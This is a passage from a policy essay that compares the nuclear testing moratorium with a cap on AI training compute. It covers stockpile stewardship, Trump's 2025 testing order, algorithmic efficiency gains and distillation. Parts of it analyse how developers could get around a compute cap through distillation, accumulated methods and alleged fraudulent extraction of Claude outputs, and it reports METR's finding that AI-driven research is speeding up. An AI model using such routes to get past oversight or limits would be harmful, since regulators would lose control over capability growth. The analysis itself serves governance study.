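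A substitute for testing therefore helps most where a country already has test data and money. It makes the ban easier to accept for the established powers but not for others, so a country in India's position can fairly describe the treaty as a rule that mainly binds countries outside that group. Mello and his co-authors say that India cited the American programme as one justification for its 1998 tests. India also had rivals in China and Pakistan, and its complaint about the treaty would have been convenient for a government that wanted to test anyway. Even so, India could use the programme, which was meant to make the ban acceptable in Washington, as an argument against the ban.

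### Did the substitutes keep the halt going?

Laboratory science did not start the halt. The Soviet and American moratoria both came before Reis's team had drawn up its plan, and France first stopped testing when its preparatory programme had barely begun. The substitutes could at most have helped the halt last.

Political pressure for a ban also came from outside the laboratories. In Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019), the physicist Frank von Hippel recalls writing a memo against testing that the activist Daniel Ellsberg passed to incoming members of the Clinton administration. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, also strongly opposed testing. Franklin Miller, then a Pentagon official (and not to be confused with George Miller), told the December 2025 symposium that she had threatened the laboratory directors with massive budget cuts unless they supported a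 zero-yield ban. He said the directors had favoured very small tests but gave in.

Critics described a payoff, and he says there was also a threat. He is only one participant, from the losing side, and he gets part of the sequence wrong. He says Clinton established stewardship to make up for the loss of small tests, but Congress had put the programme into law almost two years before the zero-yield decision. If he is right about the threat, the directors' support in 1995 is weaker evidence that they trusted the substitute.

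The United States may have stopped testing because it had already learned most of what it could from tests. Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* makes the familiar argument that America's rivals would therefore gain more from a new round of testing. This helps explain why many American experts oppose testing, but not why China stopped openly testing after 47 tests, less than a twentieth of the American total.

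The archive was also of limited use without the new science. Scheber notes that the laboratories had no chance before the halt to run tests designed to check modern codes. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, regrets that the United States never tested the effects of ageing, whereas France and China each ran at least six tests before signing the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Necessity of Testing Our Nuclear Weapons* quotes him in support of new tests, although he concluded that the United States would lose more than it gained by resuming them.

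Fear of what other countries would do is one explanation for the halt, and it fits Russia best, because its leaders have said that they will test if the United States does. This fear also matters in Washington. RAND's *Nuclear Testing Not Needed Now* (2020) warned that an American test might free India and Pakistan to test again and would strain alliances, since every other NATO member, Japan and South Korea had ratified the treaty. Scheber calls the idea that one country's test would lead others to test uninformed, because most studies of why countries seek nuclear weapons find that they act on their own interests. But Russia's stated interest is in matching the United States, and studies of why countries first acquire weapons are weak evidence of how an existing nuclear power would react.

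Testing would be unpopular in the places where it happened. Lynn Rusten of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in an Arms Control Association article that Americans would never welcome it "in their backyards". Such opposition can stop a government from testing without help from the laboratories. This argument is harder to apply to Russia, where the public has less influence and the test site is in the Arctic.

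India is the best check on these explanations. It has carried out only a handful of tests, has no programme on the scale of American stewardship and is under no treaty obligation to stop testing. Yet it has not tested since 1998, and neither has Pakistan. A country can therefore go a long time without testing even if it has no expensive substitute. India has other reasons for restraint, such as the sanctions that followed its tests. If RAND is right, India is also partly waiting for the United States to test first, so anything that keeps the Americans from testing helps keep India from testing too.

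The strongest evidence that the substitute matters comes from inside the American government. When officials in Trump's first administration discussed a test in 2020, the State Department and NNSA apparently opposed it, according to *Don't Resume Nuclear Testing*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. NNSA would have carried out the test, and its predecessors had resisted test bans for decades. Franklin Miller, like George Miller, has changed his position. He once proposed that the treaty allow very small tests, but now says he will oppose testing as long as the annual assessments find it unnecessary.

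Stewardship thus seems to have removed the main technical argument for testing in the United States, and it gave the people best placed to make that argument a reason not to. It supported a halt that had already begun for political reasons. Without stewardship, the weapons laboratories would probably have opposed the halt, though nobody can say whether it would have failed.

### Trump's order of October 2025

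On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin immediately. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that the announcement surprised many nuclear specialists. Two days later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said testing was a responsible way to make sure the weapons worked. Vice President Vance made a similar argument.

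On 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Fox News that the planned tests were "system tests" of a weapon's other parts and would involve no nuclear explosion. Exchange Monitor took him to mean subcritical experiments, which NNSA was already doing. If that is right, the government could obey the order by continuing its existing programme.

Wright could give this answer only because the country had a substitute that looked enough like testing. The experiments use plutonium and explosives, are done at the old test site and check whether a weapon will work, the concern Hegseth and Vance had raised. A government without such a programme would have had to choose between defying the president and preparing a nuclear test.

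But Trump's main complaint was about other countries. In a CBS interview broadcast at about the same time, he said that Russia and China were testing secretly and that "I don't want to be the only country that doesn't test." Admiral Richard Correll, the incoming head of Strategic Command, told Congress that neither country had conducted a nuclear explosive test, but Senator Tom Cotton then said the CIA had concluded that both had carried out tests that broke the zero-yield standard.

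*Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, who told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that by "an equal basis" the president was referring to Russian and Chinese tests that violated their moratoria. DiNanno accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons and of carrying out a test on 22 June 2020. Another official put the seismic magnitude at 2.75 but said the United States could not determine the yield because China might have muffled the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 or more.

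The public evidence does not settle the accusation. The treaty organisation detected two very small seismic events in the area that day, 12 seconds apart. Schneider thinks these may have been two nuclear explosions. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association says that the available data are inconclusive, and that the monitoring network may be unable to distinguish a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake.

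If the accusation is true, China has gained an advantage that the American laboratories cannot match, because a test of that size, unlike a subcritical experiment, can reach the start of boosting. Schneider argues that such tests could help China make warheads small enough to fit several on one missile, as well as low-yield weapons for use in its own region.

Franklin Miller accepts that Russia and China have tested secretly but does not think the United States has to do the same. He notes that Russia has also built a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a giant torpedo, and says the United States was right not to copy those either. He would spend the money on new delivery systems instead. He also argues that Russia and China never accepted the American definition of zero yield, because neither replied when the United States circulated it during the treaty talks. This conflicts with Kimball's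 statement that all five recognised nuclear powers read the treaty the same way.

So Wright's answer countered the argument that the weapons needed checking but did not address the argument about equality. DiNanno's explanation made that omission more serious, since a subcritical experiment is not equal to a test with a yield of hundreds of tons. The United States still has not tested, perhaps as much because of practical obstacles as because of Wright. Several commentators said that preparations would take years, and the experts Losey interviewed expected other countries to follow with their own tests and use them to catch up.

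### Where matters stood in December 2026

More than a year after the order, the United States had not conducted a nuclear explosive test. GAO wrote in July 2026 that the country was still observing its moratorium, on the grounds that it did not need tests to keep its warheads safe and effective. Lederer reported that in August the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the General Assembly that even considering a return to testing was dangerous. Kimball said in October that no state was openly violating the treaty, but that the halt faced "unprecedented new challenges".

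Pressure to test continues, partly for reasons that stewardship was not designed to address. Bolt (2026) reports in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* that Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, called in November for tests to find out how well modern technology would survive a nuclear attack. The annual warhead assessments do not address his concern, and NIF can expose only small samples to radiation.

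Some proposals would strengthen the halt in other ways. The Federation of American Scientists wants to require certification that a test is technically necessary before testing can resume, so that a president could not order one for political reasons. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on measures that would show what they are doing at their old test sites. Civil society groups suggested this in 2005, but some governments called it premature.

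The Trump administration has moved some way in that direction. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the administration was pressing China for such visits. The following month, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reported consultations among the nuclear-weapon states. Russia's restraint was still conditional, and the October 2025 order remained in place.

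## Better algorithms under a cap on training compute

When nuclear testing stopped, the weapons laboratories learned to get more out of their existing test records. AI developers under a training-run ban could similarly invent better training methods to get more out of the computation the ban still allowed. The laboratories used their new methods mainly to keep confidence in old warheads, but better training methods would produce more capable models, which supporters of a ban would want to prevent. How soon that happened would depend on how fast methods improved and whether the ban slowed the improvement.

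### Three ways to save compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. The largest known gain came in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Earlier designs such as the LSTM read a text one word at a time and carried forward a summary of what they had read. A transformer compares each word directly with the words before it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that older designs need about seven times as much compute to perform as well, though the figure could be anywhere from 3 to 46.

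Developers can also save compute by dividing it differently between the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). With 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a developer could train a model with a trillion parameters on a trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at Google's DeepMind found that developers should increase the model and the text in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues calculate that this newer rule, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, cuts the compute needed for large models by a factor of two to four.

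A third method, mixture of experts, splits parts of the network into many sections and uses only a few of them for each token, so the model can have more parameters without more computation per token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates from earlier studies that this halves the compute needed.

Some well-known improvements would not help a developer under such a cap. FlashAttention, for example, performs the transformer's central calculation while moving less data in memory. It saves time and energy, but the number of operations stays the same.

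### Estimating a yearly rate

Researchers usually compare methods by the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute is three times as efficient. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* explains effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A run of 10²⁵ operations with a method three times as efficient has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

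Ho and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group Epoch, estimated the yearly rate of improvement from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They used a formula in which loss falls as the numbers of parameters and tokens rise, let each parameter and token count for more every year, and fitted the yearly increase to the data. On their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which makes methods 2.8 times as efficient each year. The 95 per cent range for the halving time is wide, at 5 to 14 months.

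Over nine years, that rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Developers increased the actual compute in their largest runs about a million-fold over the same period, so greater spending contributed more than better methods. Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally, because their data show no gain of that size and they found no compelling evidence that combining all the modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

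The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, published a much higher estimate in December 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year. For each level, the analyst drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

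Ho and colleagues based their estimate on how well models predict text, while MIRI's analyst used scores on an index of capability tests, which also reflect later stages of training. MIRI's method also follows only the models that used the least compute, and measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that others have already reached. Some of these developers may have caught up by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, and MIRI's figure leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. MIRI's higher rate is therefore a better guide to how fast the compute needed for existing capabilities falls than to how fast new capabilities would appear under a cap.

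### The acceleration of 2026

The newest data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of OpenAI's models since 2022, measured after pretraining, the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use this measure to set shared safety standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It reports that the logarithm of perplexity, another way of expressing loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

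Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and OpenAI's data do not separate the two causes, so this does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that publicly known events explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president described the model that ended those failures, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had spare computing capacity and could quickly train still larger models.

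The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may make the older and newer figures hard to compare. The company admits that its sample of test text is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it was.

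If gw is right, the episode is a small preview of a ban. Research continued while the runs stayed about the same size, and its benefits appeared all at once when OpenAI trained on a larger scale. Developers under a ban could build up ideas in the same way and use them together when the ban ended or when one of them broke it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has raised a similar concern that companies could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better ways to train, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

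Models can also improve without any change in pretraining loss. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Yet the models became much more capable, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. For example, Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage at all.

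In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue if pretraining stopped improving. He studied models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open-model frontier. He does not know whether the result holds for the leading companies' models. A cap on all training compute would at least count the compute used in reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining would miss. But Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining methods, so their rate leaves out any improvement in the methods used after pretraining.

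### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

Suppose a ban sets the cap at C operations and methods become r times as efficient each year. After t years, the effective compute of a run at the cap is

C × rᵗ

measured in operations with today's methods. With a cap of 10²⁵ and r = 3, a run at the cap is worth 3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 9 × 10²⁵ after two. After about 4.2 years it is worth 10²⁷, a hundred times the cap, since 3 to the power 4.2 is about 100. If r is 10, the same growth takes two years.

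Regulators would have to divide the cap by r every year to hold effective compute steady. The table shows both calculations for the range of published rates.

| Yearly improvement | r | Years until a capped run is worth 100 times the cap | Cap needed after two years to hold 10²⁵ steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 14 months | 1.8 | 7.8 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
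| Threefold | 3 | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Halves every 5 months | 5.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Tenfold | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 16-fold | 16 | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 60-fold | 60 | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

A cap that looks strict therefore gains between one and eight years, depending on which estimate is right. The calculation assumes that r would stay the same under a ban, but all the estimates come from years in which developers were using more compute every year, and a ban would end that growth for the largest runs.

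### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tested that assumption. They trained small language models with one modern feature removed or replaced at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed. Most features cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the change from the LSTM to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

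These gains were far too small to explain the 22,000-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and got a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling added a factor of 3.7 at that size, and improvements that work equally well at any size added a factor of only about 2.6.

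Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total. Their share stayed above half when the researchers varied the gap between the two trends by 25 per cent in either direction.

Part of the measured progress therefore came from using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of identical mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series seems to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, although the method never changes, and does not improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The apparent gains over LSTMs would stop under a fixed cap.

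By the figures of Gundlach and colleagues, a developer that already had the transformer in 2017 and had to stay at 1.3 × 10²² operations would have gained roughly 3.7 times 2.6, or a little under tenfold, by 2023. That is about 1.5-fold a year, at which a capped run would take some 12 years to gain a factor of 100. Gundlach and colleagues left out better training text and better tokenizers because the evidence was too uncertain. Adding their highest figures for both, threefold and 1.68-fold, raises the rate to about 1.9-fold a year and shortens the time to about seven years. Both rates are well below the 2.8-fold a year of Ho and colleagues.

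But the rate is slow only when measured from after the transformer's invention. A developer still using LSTMs at that size would have gained 352-fold from that one invention. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in long stretches of small refinements, interrupted by rare changes of design. This is worse for a cap than steady progress, because regulators could lower the cap on schedule for years and then one new design could erase the whole margin. A cap at 10²⁵ would also leave plenty of room for a design that works best at scale, since it would allow almost a thousand times the compute of the runs in their 2023 calculation.

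An important weakness of the experiments is their small scale. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and 10²² operations is a very long extrapolation from there. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers and little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

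### How much compute the research needs

A ban might also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers need compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much they have needed in the past. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and in their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

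The researchers who invented the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so can be checked without a full training run. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers could use no more compute than OpenAI had needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. A limit of eight H100s, the AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would also have allowed about half.

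Both limits are far tighter than a training-run ban because they restrict all of a researcher's computing, not just the largest runs. The innovation on Barnett's list that needed the most computation, a way of training a model to predict several tokens at once, used 3.85 × 10²³ operations across all its reported experiments, about 1/26 of a 10²⁵ cap. None of the reported experiments for the 36 innovations would have exceeded such a cap.

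Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the measured gains, on the logarithmic scale, to the transformer, which was one of the innovations that took the least compute to develop. Limiting research to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed the transformer and ruled out the Chinchilla study, which used about 10²³ operations. On this evidence, such a limit would have preserved more than half of the gains.

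The figures for compute are too low in one way, because published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirms a method at scale. The figures also leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Barnett thinks they may be too high in another way, since researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and give up sooner on poor ideas. A shortage of compute might also lead them to methods that suit small runs.

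The compute used to develop new methods has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ operations in 2028 and 10²⁵ around 2030. Even then, a ban on large runs would not necessarily block it, because that total is spread over many separate runs.

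Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back progress. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that it would, because more compute lets researchers test more ideas. Gundlach and colleagues add that small experiments can mislead. A method that works best at scale may look unimpressive or even do harm in a small test, so nobody would know to pursue it. For example, the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small.

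The evidence on the other side comes from METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI systems working on AI research probably caused most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

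METR's finding is about a company with a growing supply of compute, so it cannot show what would happen if the supply stopped growing. It does suggest that r might rise during a ban, because companies could still use the models they already had as researchers. The acceleration would presumably level off if companies could not replace those models with much better ones, but it might already be enough to double the rate.

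A training-run ban would also free compute for experiments. A company that gave up one run of 10²⁷ operations could instead carry out a hundred legal runs of 10²⁵. Because no legal run could exceed the cap, researchers could test each idea at full size, which would avoid much of the problem with small experiments. Nuclear weapon designers cannot do this under zero yield, because no permitted experiment reaches the point at which a warhead works. Developers would miss ideas that help only above the cap, but those would matter mainly to a developer that planned to break the ban. Companies that had made very large runs before the ban would have an advantage in finding them, much as the United States benefits from its archive of test data.

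Research would therefore probably slow less under a training-run ban than the work on scale-dependent gains might suggest. The better-supported claim in that work is that some past progress was only a by-product of growing compute. If a cap restricted single runs and left research free, it seems reasonable to guess that algorithmic efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year, with a real chance of sudden jumps and of a higher rate if AI systems speed up the research.

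### Who gains from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two ways that efficiency gains help developers. Through the access effect, a given capability needs less compute, so developers with smaller budgets can reach it. Through the performance effect, a developer with a large budget can get a stronger model for the same spending. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and others follow as it becomes cheaper.

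A ban on large training runs would not change the access effect, because that effect works through runs below the cap. At r = 3, a developer that has only enough compute for 10²³ operations will be able to match today's 10²⁵ run in about 4.2 years, with or without a ban.

The ban would remove part of the performance effect, and a lower cap would remove more of it. Suppose the largest runs before the ban used 10²⁷ operations and the cap is 10²⁵. Without the ban, a threefold improvement in methods would have given the leading company the equivalent of a 3 × 10²⁷ run, with capabilities nobody had seen. Under the ban, the same improvement gives it the equivalent of a 3 × 10²⁵ run, which would produce a weaker model than the ones it has already stored. If methods improved threefold each year, new training runs would take about four years to reach the old frontier. After that, better methods would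 advance the frontier again.

A ban that froze runs at their existing size would give no such pause. It would stop the growth in compute, but the leaders would immediately use each better method to train a more capable model. According to Barnett, the frontier models of 2025 used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A cap of 10²⁵ imposed that year would have given a pause of at most about two years at r = 3.

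A low cap would also narrow the gap between developers. At r = 3, a company whose budget limits it to 10²⁵ operations is about four years behind one that can use 10²⁷. If the law holds both to 10²⁵, they differ only in their methods, their data and the models they trained before the ban. Pilz, Heim and Brown see some value in the leaders' head start, because the leaders can study a dangerous capability and warn others before it spreads. Under a fixed cap, every company that could afford a capped run and knew the best methods would pass the old frontier at about the same time, so that warning period would largely disappear.

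## Distillation and other ways to build on existing models

Under a ban on large training runs, a company could still build on the models it already had, which takes far less compute than training a new one from scratch. It could distil one of them, which means training another model to imitate it. It could also train an old model further, or let it reason for longer each time it was used. A ban that limited only the size of each new run could fail to prevent most of the capability gained in these ways.

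### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their aim was to make models smaller. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year, describes it as moving knowledge from a "cumbersome" model, which is slow and expensive to run, into a convenient one. For a language model, the original version works like this:

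1. The teacher reads a passage and gives a probability for every possible next word. After "The doctor picked up the", it might give 40 per cent to "phone", 25 per cent to "chart" and almost nothing to "moon".
2. The student reads the same passage and gives its own probabilities.
3. The training software adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Ordinary text shows only the word that came next. The teacher model's probabilities also show which other words would have made sense, so the student model learns more from each example.

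This version needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Most people now use "distillation" for the simpler method of training the student on text the teacher has written. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests "synthetic data" as a better name. The most useful text is the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. A developer collects hard questions, has the teacher write out its reasoning and answers, discards the poor ones and trains the student to predict the rest word by word.

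In other forms of distillation, the student writes the answer and a teacher scores it, or a model learns from another version of itself. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), all of these are common in the later training of leading models.

### How large was the s1 run?

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how cheap this can be. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly mathematics, and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that two ordinary models could solve. From the remaining 24,496 they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions that had needed long reasoning. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which means they trained it a little further on this small set of examples.

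The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic normally used for training, so the run used at most

16 chips × 1,560 seconds × 10¹⁵ = 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is 1/400,000 of a cap of 10²⁵. Yet the model went from 8 to 15 correct answers on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and reached 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. The teacher got 18.

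The 26 minutes of fine-tuning achieved so much because others had already trained the models it built on. Alibaba has said that it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens would have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 140,000 times as many as the fine-tuning. Google has not published the training compute of the teacher, so the table uses two other reasoning models of the period, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, as stand-ins. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that they took 4 × 10²⁴ and, very roughly, 4 × 10²⁵ operations, respectively.

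| What the count includes | Operations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | At most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Fine-tuning and the base model | About 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Both, plus a teacher that took as much compute as R1 | About 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Both, plus a teacher that took as much compute as o1 | About 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

The same 26-minute run can therefore fall far below a cap of 10²⁵ or well above it, depending on whether the teacher's training compute is included. Counting only the fine-tuning ignores the compute that produced the capability the student takes from the teacher. Counting the teacher's training in full adds the same compute to every student's total, although Google trained the teacher only once and for other purposes.

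### How much of the teacher a student keeps

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 along with several students, which it had trained on about 800,000 examples written by R1, or around four billion tokens. One pass over that text by a student with 32 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ cap. The table gives percentage scores on the AIME, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (doctoral-level science questions). Sizes are the number of parameters a model uses for each token.

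| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no distillation | 32 billion | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a simple way to measure the result, as the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closes:

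(student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before).

Measured from the undistilled Qwen model, the largest student closed 86 per cent of the gap with its teacher on the AIME and 58 per cent on GPQA. GPQA depends more on knowing facts, and a few billion tokens of worked reasoning contain few facts. Epoch AI also finds that the "mini" versions of OpenAI's models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall.

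Very small students learn much less. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training a three-billion-parameter model on reasoning from recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The model's score on school arithmetic problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55. On MATH, a harder test, it reached only 12 to 16 per cent, one to five points more than a student trained on just the questions and final answers.

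A stronger teacher does not always help either. Apple researchers found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that better teachers produce better students only until the teacher is too far ahead of the student. *DOPD* (2026) reviews several studies that reached similar conclusions. On some tasks in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), at least one student performed worse after distillation than before.

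Based on this mixed evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for one narrow skill. Epoch would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

### Accusations of copying

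The owner of a teacher model may not want others to distill it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign so far, with 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic reported even larger figures in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

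| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Accused again, no count |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

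The White House made the same accusation in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three American security agencies described the extraction as systematic, according to CyberScoop. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

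China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. A spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and routine, but objects to companies doing it by fraud and without permission. Some American developers also build products on free Chinese models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

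Nobody outside the companies has checked the counts of exchanges. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank that takes the threat seriously, presents the earlier counts as allegations and adds that the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models does not prove that distillation caused it. The counts also don't measure how much a student model learned from the exchanges.

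Even the largest alleged campaign, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would have fitted easily into one training run under a cap of 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI uses an estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would put the total at about 1.5 trillion tokens. A model with 32 billion parameters could train on all of them with about 3 × 10²³ operations, 3 per cent of the cap.

### Would a frozen teacher only spread capability?

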